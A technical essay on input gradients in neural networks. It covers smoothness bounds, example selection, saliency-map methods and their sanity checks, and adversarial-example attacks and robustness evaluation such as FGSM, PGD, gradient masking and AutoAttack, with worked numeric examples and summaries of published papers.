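Stability requires the curvature in any one direction to be at most 2/η, so the sum over all directions can be as large as 2/η times the number of weights. This limit is very loose. One of Ma and Ying's networks had roughly 890,000 weights, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the limit on the sum is about 18 million. Ma and Ying also derive limits on higher powers of the gradients, which tighten with smaller batches as well as larger learning rates. They use these limits to bound the test error, also assuming that nearly every test input lies close to a training input and that the weight gradients don't grow too quickly nearby. The theory gives a reason to expect smoother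 networks from larger steps and smaller batches, but it can't predict how smooth a particular network will be.

Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on 5,000 Fashion-MNIST images from five classes and a convolutional network on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, five times for each setting. As expected, their scatter plots show that solutions with smaller weight gradients also had smaller input gradients, and both tended to be smaller after training with large learning rates or small batches. A residual network trained on part of CIFAR-100 gave similar results. They don't report a correlation coefficient, and the datasets are small, but the convolutional results are useful because the simple derivation doesn't cover them. The results may also explain why Novak and colleagues found larger Jacobian norms after full-batch training, although that comparison also changed the optimiser.

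The bound on the average squared gradient contains ‖W₁‖², so it could fail in practice if the first layer kept growing. In the Fashion-MNIST network, ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 at the start to 2.26 after 20,000 updates and then hardly changed, reaching 2.27 after 50,000. This growth alone loosens the bound by a factor of nearly five.

### From small gradients to stable ones

The May 2026 preprint *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour) extends the argument to how quickly the input gradient changes as the input moves, which matters for saliency maps. It claims that a larger learning rate η lowers the expected curvature of the loss with respect to the input. It starts from an earlier result that limits the sum of weight curvatures to 2/η, regardless of the number of weights. A second result converts weight curvature into input curvature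 through a factor c(x), which depends on the size of each layer's values, weights and derivatives.

Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that training is close to a stable minimum, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that c(x) doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. Even with these assumptions, their proof seems incomplete to me. It shows that the upper limit on input curvature falls, but the actual curvature could fall less, or even rise, if it started far below the limit. They say that the gap between the two shrinks at higher learning rates, but this works against their conclusion, because the curvature falls only if the limit falls by more than the gap does.

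The experiments are more convincing than the proof. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer from scratch on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and searched for input changes that would alter the direction of the input gradient as much as possible. Their measure runs from 0, for no change, to about 2, for a complete reversal. Raising the learning rate close to the point where training becomes unstable lowered it from 0.61 to 0.10 for the ResNet, and from 0.11 to 0.07 for the transformer. (The transformer needed a learning rate ten times lower in its final layer to train at all.)

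Accuracy also rose, from 77% to 83% for the ResNet and from 67% to 73% for the transformer. The baseline used a conservative learning rate so that several competing methods could also train with it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from comparing against a poorly tuned network. The measure also doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so it can't show whether input gradients became smaller.

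In a three-layer network trained on MNIST, higher learning rates gave more stable gradients well before training had converged, a stage the theory doesn't cover. The factor c(x) also rose with the learning rate, mostly late in training, as the third assumption requires. Mehrpanah and colleagues caution that the argument may not hold for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. Adam, which is commonly used to train language models, is an adaptive optimiser.

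### Choosing examples to train on

The length of an example's input gradient is a poor guide to which examples to train on more. Rearranging the norm inequality gives ‖G‖ ≥ ‖g‖·‖x‖/‖W₁‖, so the input gradient of the loss puts a lower bound on the norm of the first-layer weight gradient. In the small network, the bound is 3.33 and the actual norm is 4.47. But a short input gradient doesn't guarantee a small weight gradient, and in a fully connected network ‖δ‖·‖x‖ gives the exact norm of the weight gradient anyway.

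A strong effect on the weights may also be harmful. A mislabelled image can have a large loss gradient for the same reason as a difficult but correctly labelled one, because the model appears to be confidently wrong about both. It might make sense to show the difficult image more often, but the mislabelled one should be corrected or removed. Score gradients don't solve this problem, since a single one contains no information about whether the label is right, and VoG only weakly separates images with shuffled labels from the rest.

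Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Human Not in the Loop*, tested VoG as a way to order training examples. They used 1,865 elbow X-rays and first trained a network for 30 epochs to get the scores. A new network then saw mostly low-scoring images early in each epoch, with the order gradually becoming random over later epochs. These are the results for telling fractures from normal elbows, averaged over five runs:

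| Training order | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.0% | 1.6 points |
| Easy first, by VoG | 78.6% | 0.4 points |
| Easy first, by a radiologist's scores | 78.5% | 1.1 points |
| Hard first, by VoG | 76.1% | 2.0 points |

The gain over random order is 3.6 points, or about six images in each test set of 173. VoG did no better than the radiologist's scores here, but it gave higher average accuracy when the task was to distinguish normal elbows from three types of fracture. For those fracture types, Zhou and colleagues found no clear match between VoG and the radiologist's scores, so the two may capture different kinds of difficulty.

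Because every image still appeared in every epoch, this experiment tests the order of the training examples, not which examples to train on. Testing that choice would require training on equally large subsets picked by VoG, by the loss and at random, then comparing test accuracy. Neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues did this. Until someone shows that VoG beats the loss, which training computes anyway, I would use VoG to pick images for a person to check and simpler measures to select training data.

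## Saliency maps and the tests they have faced

For an image classifier, a saliency map is usually a heat map laid over the photograph to check whether a network that labels it "dog" responds to the dog or to the lawn. The simplest map is the score gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied to deep image classifiers in 2013. Later methods multiply the gradient by the input or average it over several inputs, mostly to deal with flat regions and visual noise. However, a gradient measures sensitivity, and the pixels a score is most sensitive to may not be the ones that produced it.

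### From a gradient to a map

Write f for the score to explain, normally the logit of the predicted class. The plain gradient map gives coordinate i the score

|∂f/∂xᵢ|,

or the same derivative with its sign if the direction matters. For the small network at (1, 2) this is (2, 1).

Gradient times input uses xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ instead, which gives (2, 2). These scores add up to the output of 4, so they look more like contributions than sensitivities. The scores add up this way when f is linear, and also for any ReLU network without biases, because scaling such a network's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, write that it happens only when f is linear, which is slightly too strict.

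SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the small network's average is about (2.17, 0.72), because the noise sometimes switches on the first hidden unit. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of f. Some versions average the absolute values of the gradients instead, and the result is no longer the gradient of a smoothed model.

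Integrated Gradients needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Software typically approximates the integral by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. The line from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 2) passes through the points (α, 2α). The first hidden unit receives α − 2α = −α and stays off, while the second receives 2α and stays on. The gradient is therefore (2, 1) along the whole line, and the attributions are 1·2 = 2 and 2·1 = 2.

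The attributions sum to 4, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it holds for any differentiable f. By the chain rule, f changes along the line at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ over the coordinates, and integrating that rate gives f(x) − f(x′).

Averaging the gradient along a path helps when the function is flat at the input. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Along that path, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the change in x, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1.

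| Method | Small network at (1, 2) | Flat function at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Gradient times input | (2, 2) | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 1 | (2.17, 0.72) | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (2, 2) | 1 |

The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline. With (1, 0) as the baseline, where the small network outputs 3, the attributions become (0, 1). The first coordinate gets no credit because it has the same value in the baseline and the input. For the same reason, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even when those pixels are part of the object in the picture, such as a black cat.

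Sarpong and Commey don't regard such disagreements as errors, since each baseline defines a different comparison. They classify methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path, the set of altered inputs, and the quantity that a backward rule preserves. When two maps differ in these choices, their disagreement may reveal nothing about the model. Disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

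### The same predictions with different score gradients

Score gradients can change without any change in the classifier's probabilities, and no choice of baseline fixes this. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows this by adding the same function g(x) to every logit of a classifier. The softmax divides exp(fᵢ + g) by the sum of exp(fⱼ + g) over all classes, so exp(g) cancels and every probability stays the same at every input. But each score gradient changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

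Suppose the small network's output is the logit for class A, and class B always has a logit of 0. The score gradient for A at (1, 2) is (2, 1). Adding −2x₁ + 5x₂ to both logits changes this gradient to (0, 6), so the first input seems irrelevant, yet the two classifiers give identical probabilities for every input. Integrated Gradients on a single logit has the same weakness, because it adds the attributions of the added term to those of the original logit.

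The loss gradient escapes. For correct class c and predicted probabilities pⱼ, it is

−∇f_c + Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ.

Adding ∇g to every score gradient changes this by −∇g + (Σⱼ pⱼ)∇g, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The gradient of the difference between two logits also stays the same. In the example, it is (2, 1) − (0, 0) before the change and (0, 6) − (−2, 5) after it, and both equal (2, 1). Mapping this difference is a better way to learn why a classifier preferred A to B than mapping A's logit alone.

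Srinivas and Fleuret don't think the loss gradient is reliable either. It is close to zero when the classifier is confident, so small irregularities left by training can outweigh it. They also show that adding a fine ripple, ε·sin(mx), changes the loss by at most ε but can change each gradient entry by mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while each gradient entry can change by 1. This second construction seems less damaging than the first, because the ripple does alter the function and the gradient is correct for the altered function.

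The logit argument proves that score gradients can be unrelated to a network's classifications, but not that ordinary training makes them so. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the gradients of ordinary networks look as sensible as they do. Their hypothesis treats each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images of its class, so the score gradient points towards more typical images of that class. If training happens to bring this implicit density close to the real one, the gradients will resemble real objects.

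To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. One was trained normally, one with an extra term that improved the density, one with a term that worsened it, and one with a penalty on the size of the score gradient. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean pixel value and measured the remaining accuracy. If a map correctly marks those pixels as unimportant, accuracy should stay high. The gradients of the improved-density and gradient-penalty networks did best, and those of the worsened-density network did worst. However, test accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78.0% to 72.2% with the term that improved the density and to 76.6% with the gradient penalty.

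Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of maps to choose pixels for the same ordinary network. Surprisingly, the network's own gradients were a worse guide to its behaviour than the gradients of the improved-density and gradient-penalty networks. So a map can score well because it reflects what images of a class generally look like, which is little help to someone looking for a quirk of one model. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid maps based on logit gradients where possible.

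### Randomising the weights and the labels

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputes the map at each stage. They applied it to Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages, and to smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The second test trains one network on the true labels and another on shuffled labels, continuing until the second network has memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, and compares the two networks' maps for the same images.

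The plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradient entries to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. In the Inception maps, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been given random weights, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after randomization reflected this similarity. But with the signs included, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply gradients by the input (or by its difference from a baseline), so even a random gradient gives a digit-shaped map if the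 digit sits on a background of zeros. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

Later papers have summarised this result in opposite ways, and neither summary is quite right, because randomisation changed the signs in the maps but not their overall look. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, count both methods among those that don't respond to randomisation, while Sarpong and Commey list both as passing.

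Some researchers accepted the test and tried to do better on it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that a handwritten 3 is still visible in a gradient-times-input map from a network fitted to randomised data, and presents a modified method that removes the digit from the map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves backpropagation unmodified responded to random weights, although the result depends on how the weights are drawn.

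*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the test itself. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore made images containing both a digit and a shape, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and the maps differed from those of a random network. This suggests that guided backpropagation's earlier failure depended partly on the data.

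Passing these tests is weak evidence that a saliency map is correct. The tests can detect a map that doesn't depend on the model's weights, but they don't show whether a map highlights the right pixels. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and drew a map of pure noise would pass, because its map would change whenever the weights did.

### Keeping some pixels and retraining

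Shah and colleagues tested the choice of pixels more directly, with a method they call DiffROAR. They train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of the score gradient. Then they make two altered datasets, one keeping only the top k% of pixels in each image and the other only the bottom k%, with the rest set to zero. They train a new network of the same architecture on each dataset and subtract the bottom-k% network's test accuracy from the top-k% network's. The difference is zero on average for a random ranking and positive for a ranking that puts informative pixels first. They retrain because the original network never saw images with most pixels missing and might fail on them for that reason alone.

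The experiments used fully connected networks on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST, and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes. Shah and colleagues averaged the results over five runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
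| Fashion-MNIST | About the same as random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |

A negative result means that a new network learned less from the pixels with the largest gradients than from those with the smallest. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with loss gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret's argument can't explain that failure, because adding the same function to every logit doesn't change the loss gradient.

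DiffROAR measures which pixels carry information about the label, but the original network may have relied on others. The pattern of missing pixels could also reveal the class. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset where it is known which part of each image determines the class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square patch with lines through it, which is the same for both classes.

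Networks reached 99.99% test accuracy on BlockMNIST, and blanking out the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks were large in both blocks. When Shah and colleagues fixed the digit at the top of every image, these gradients highlighted the digit and mostly ignored the other block. They call the original problem feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where useful features appear in other images.

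They prove a version of this for simplified data, where the signal can appear in any of the first half of the blocks but not in the others. For these data, there is an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer that separates the classes by the largest possible margin, and its loss gradient is equally large in every block where the signal could appear and zero in the rest. They also trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on data with ten coordinates, where one of the first five was 1 or −1 and the rest were 0. It classified every test point correctly, and its gradient gave the first five coordinates equal weight.

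A simple function behaves in the same way. Suppose the output is the sum of the first five coordinates, and the input has a 1 in second place and zeros elsewhere. The output is 1, and the gradient is 1 for each of the five. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because raising any of the five would raise the output, but it doesn't show which coordinate produced the 1. Gradient times input does, scoring 1 for the second coordinate and 0 for the others, but only because the others are exactly zero. In BlockMNIST the uninformative block has a patch drawn in it, so multiplying by the input wouldn't remove that block from the map.

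### Why robust networks have image-like gradients

On BlockMNIST, networks trained to resist adversarial examples had gradients that highlighted the digit and left the patch almost blank. On photographs, the gradients of such networks often trace the outline of the object, while those of ordinary networks look more like noise. Shah and colleagues do not settle how adversarial training reduces leakage in general, but their ten-coordinate data suggest one way it could.

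They trained a robust network on these data against an attacker who can change each coordinate by at most 0.35. This attacker easily defeats a function that adds up the first five coordinates, because lowering each one by 0.35 changes the output from 1 to 1 − 5·0.35 = −0.75, which has the wrong sign. Suppose instead that a network treats any coordinate between −0.35 and 0.35 as zero, and moves larger values towards zero by 0.35 before adding them up. After the same attack, the signal coordinate is 0.65 and contributes 0.3, while the others contribute nothing, so the sign is still right. Ignoring small values also makes the network's gradient on the original input 1 at the signal coordinate and 0 everywhere else.

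Something similar may happen with images. An ordinary network can use faint patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change would reverse. Adversarial training penalizes reliance on these patterns, which leaves the network sensitive to larger structures such as strokes and outlines. By the formula for worst-case changes, an attack raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so adversarial training also discourages a gradient spread thinly over many pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training might also improve the implicit density, as their gradient penalty seemed to do.

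An image-like gradient shows that the network's score is more sensitive to the pixels around the object than to the rest, but not that the map explains the decision faithfully, since an edge detector produces image-like pictures without any network. The BlockMNIST result is better evidence than appearance because the uninformative patch also has edges, and the robust networks' gradients mostly didn't highlight it. However, a robust network's map describes only that network and can't be used to explain an ordinary one already deployed.

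Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured how much adversarial training improves the maps. They also tested a third kind of network, which combines adversarial training with a block that blurs the network's internal values. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. Concentration is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of the total. Faithfulness is higher the faster accuracy falls as the top-scoring pixels are removed.

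| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Concentration, plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness, plain gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness, Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Changing the training made the maps much more concentrated but only slightly more faithful, and on Fashion-MNIST the plain gradient's faithfulness fell from 0.22 to 0.21. Switching from the plain gradient to Integrated Gradients made a bigger difference and does not reduce accuracy. On Imagenette, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%, and blurring lowered it further to 66.6%.

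Adversarial training also made the maps steadier when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images. However, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 (lower is better). Blurring reduced it only to 2.54, although it helped more on Fashion-MNIST. Some of the increase may occur because adversarial training makes the logits change less, which would raise the ratio even if the map were just as steady.

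Bhusal and colleagues then showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarial ones and 3.33 with blurring. Average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. The students reported more trust in networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate. The study measured how convincing the maps were. Testing whether that trust was justified would require an experiment in which people use the maps to spot mistakes.

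### Gradient maps for language models

In a language model, the gradient has several numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), one for every entry of the token's embedding. A saliency map reduces these to one score per token, for example by multiplying each number by the matching embedding entry and adding the results. Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline, usually an embedding of zeros or of a special masking token. Most points on the line from the baseline to a real token's embedding don't correspond to any token, so the method averages gradients mostly at inputs the model would never receive.

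Even so, Integrated Gradients seems to be the best of the standard gradient methods here. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attribution to choose tokens, then uses those tokens to build corrections to a model's internal values. It compared Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and found Integrated Gradients the most reliable for both text-only models and models that also take images.

Saliency maps do less well when the evidence is spread across many words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested a range of methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, by removing the tokens that each method ranked highest. The tasks were recalling facts, answering questions about a passage, and judging whether film reviews were positive. On the reviews, where many words contribute to the sentiment, all the existing methods did much worse than the paper's own method. *DMDIntel*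 (2026) reports a related problem on HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. Hiding the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy a lot, but those words were mostly explicit slurs and insults, and the method missed words that mattered because of their context.

These two results are consistent, but both papers were promoting a rival method. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method may score better on such tests simply because the altered prompt retains more information, and proposes keeping that amount equal across methods. Small samples are another problem. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies four faithfulness tests to gradient times input and several other methods on six models, but with only seven prompts.

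A dataset with a known answer, like BlockMNIST, would avoid some of these difficulties. Bastings and colleagues proposed a protocol of this kind for text classifiers, which Sarpong and Commey describe. The experimenter plants a word that gives away the label, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether the saliency map ranks that word near the top.

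## Making adversarial examples

The input gradient shows which pixels a classifier is sensitive to and which way to change each one to make the classifier do worse. The standard way to make an adversarial example is to change each pixel in the direction given by the gradient's sign. The change must stay within a stated limit ε, which for images usually applies to each colour value separately. With ε = 8/255, each value on the usual 0–255 scale may change by up to 8.

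### One step along the signs

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, computes the loss gradient once and moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its sign:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The worst-case change moves each input coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. This raises the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, as estimated earlier. The size of an entry doesn't affect the step, because each coordinate has its own limit. If the limit applied to the length of the whole change, the best step would point in the direction of the gradient.

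In the small network, the loss gradient at (1, 2) is (2, 1), so both components are positive. With ε = 0.1, the input becomes (1.1, 2.1), the output rises from 4 to 4.3, and the loss rises from 0.5 to ½·1.3² = 0.845. The first-order prediction for the new loss is 0.5 + 0.1·3 = 0.8.

The gap comes from the curvature of the squared error. The output rises by exactly the predicted 0.3, but squaring the error makes the loss rise by ½·0.3² = 0.045 more than predicted. If ε were ten times smaller, this extra term would be a hundred times smaller.

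Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 (blank paper) to 1 (ink). A change of this size is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. A classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On an ImageNet photograph, an ε of 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, changed the classification made by GoogLeNet, a large convolutional network.

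### Several steps with a projection

A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, which may point the wrong way further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It goes:

1. Start at the original input x, or at a random point within the limit.
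2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a step size α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back inside the limit, by setting any coordinate that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with Π for the projection, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))).

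The attack increases the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss. With α = 0.04 and ε = 0.1, the small network's input moves to (1.04, 2.04), then (1.08, 2.08), then (1.12, 2.12), which the projection changes to (1.1, 2.1). The single step gives the same result because the signs never change. For images, software also clips the values to the valid pixel range.

The random start matters when the first gradient is uninformative. If the small network's target is 4, the loss and its gradient are both zero at (1, 2), so a sign step does not change the input. From a random start at (1.05, 2), PGD ends at (1.1, 2.1), where the output is 4.3, and from (0.95, 2) it ends at (0.9, 1.9), where the output is 3.7. The loss is 0.045 at both end points.

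Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs for each image ended about as far apart as random points within the perturbation limit, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. This doesn't rule out a rare input with a much higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

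PGD can't be applied directly to text because text has no intermediate points between tokens, but gradients with respect to a language model's token embeddings can guide a search over possible texts.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain these results with a single weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have an average size of m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. The total change therefore grows with n, even though no input moves by more than ε. They argue that networks made of ReLU and similar units are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes this as the generally accepted explanation and sets out to challenge it.

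The actual growth is slower than the formula suggests, because m normally shrinks as n grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that training usually starts from random weights with a typical size proportional to 1/√n, which keeps each unit's output at a similar scale whatever the number of inputs. The worst-case change then grows in proportion to √n.

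A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. A weighted sum of these values with random weights of ±1/√n is typically no larger than about 1. If each value can change by at most ε = 8/255, the worst-case change moves the sum by ε√n, or about 12, while changes of the same size with random signs typically move it by about 0.03. This fits the observation in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), that it takes very strong random noise to fool most networks.

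Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √n growth carries over to deep networks, whatever the number and width of the layers. They assume that:

- ReLU switches off half of the hidden units, independently of the weights
- the weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit
- weights in different layers are independent, and different weights of the same unit are uncorrelated
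- every input coordinate connects to the output through the same pattern of layer sizes, which is only approximately true at the edges of an image in a convolutional network.

These assumptions describe a network before training, and the theorem doesn't cover residual networks. Replacing some layers with average pooling, which averages neighbouring values, makes the gradients smaller.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After training, the L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, and networks trained on larger images were easier to fool. Test accuracy was about the same at every size.

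Copying pixels adds no information, so this experiment also shows that a large input isn't enough to make a network vulnerable. A network could average the 64 copies of each pixel in the largest images, and its gradient would then have the same L1 norm as on the originals. Ordinary training didn't produce such a network. When the networks were trained on PGD examples instead, their vulnerability depended less on image size and eventually not at all, though by then accuracy had begun to fall.

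Other researchers attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data, and have proved that robust classification gets harder in high dimensions if the examples are spread evenly in all directions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reply that images aren't spread out this way, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and more so at higher resolution.

A more direct objection is that networks aren't linear over the distance an attack covers. In a ReLU network, a new linear region begins wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. In the small network, for example, the score gradient jumps from (2, 1) to (3, 0) when this happens. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its fast gradient sign version lie in different linear regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. It concludes that these results falsify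 the linear explanation.

That conclusion seems too strong. If each crossing changes the gradient only slightly, the total change can stay close to the linear prediction even after many crossings. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average gradient norm almost determined how vulnerable their CIFAR-10 networks were, regardless of how they were trained. But their attacks changed pixels by only 0.5% of the range, about a sixth of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues found that successful changes aligned less with the original gradient as ε grew, and some pointed partly against it. The linear account therefore probably explains why very small changes can do damage, but it is less reliable at the sizes that benchmarks use.

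Gradient measurements also depend on which images researchers use. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. Someone who checked only the training images would have wrongly concluded that the network was becoming less vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### Gradient masking

A network with small input gradients can still be easy to fool. Under gradient masking, the gradient gives an attack little or no useful direction, even though inputs that fool the network exist within the perturbation limit.

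Suppose a defence rounds each input to one decimal place before the small network receives it. Tiny changes to (1, 2) now have no effect, so the gradient is zero and a sign step leaves the input unchanged. The input (1.1, 2.1) still raises the loss to 0.845. An attacker who leaves out the rounding when computing the gradient gets (2, 1) again and reaches (1.1, 2.1) in one step.

Masking can also happen without any such defence. Let the small network's output be the logit of the correct class, A, and let class B always have a logit of 3.8. At (1, 2) A's logit is 4, so the classifier picks A, and the loss gradient is about (−0.90, −0.45). A sign step with ε = 0.1 gives (0.9, 1.9), where A's logit is only 3.7 and the classifier picks B. Multiplying both logits by 1,000 doesn't change any decisions, including the mistake at (0.9, 1.9). But the probability of B at (1, 2) is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which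 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the computed loss gradient is zero and the attack fails. An attack that instead uses the gradient of the difference between the logits, which is (2,000, 1,000), succeeds.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* how often masking had misled researchers. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that were claimed, without a mathematical guarantee, to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masking. Some had steps with missing or incorrect gradients, like the rounding above, some added randomness that made the gradient vary from run to run, and others used computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that vanishing or exploding gradients often occur when a defence runs a network repeatedly,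 feeding each output back in as the next input.

One symptom of masking is that attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it. An attacker without access can, for example, make adversarial examples on a different network, since they often fool other networks as well. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls it a strong indication of masking when such attacks succeed and gradient attacks fail, because extra information shouldn't make an attacker weaker.

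The absence of symptoms is much weaker evidence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise declaring a defence free of masking because it shows none of five common symptoms, since the list doesn't cover every case. Proof requires a bound on the change in output that holds for every input within the limit. The small network's Lipschitz constant of 3 provides such a bound. With ε = 0.1, the input can move a distance of at most 0.141, so no attack can change the output by more than 0.424. The actual maximum change is 0.3.

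### AutoAttack and the current standings

For large networks such bounds are usually too loose to be useful, so researchers mostly measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and limit. A weak or badly tuned attack makes this number too high. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced, reduces the risk by running four attacks with fixed settings:

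- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary classification loss
- APGD-DLR, the same method with a ratio of logit differences as its loss, which doesn't change when someone multiplies all the logits by 1,000
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the classification
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradient.

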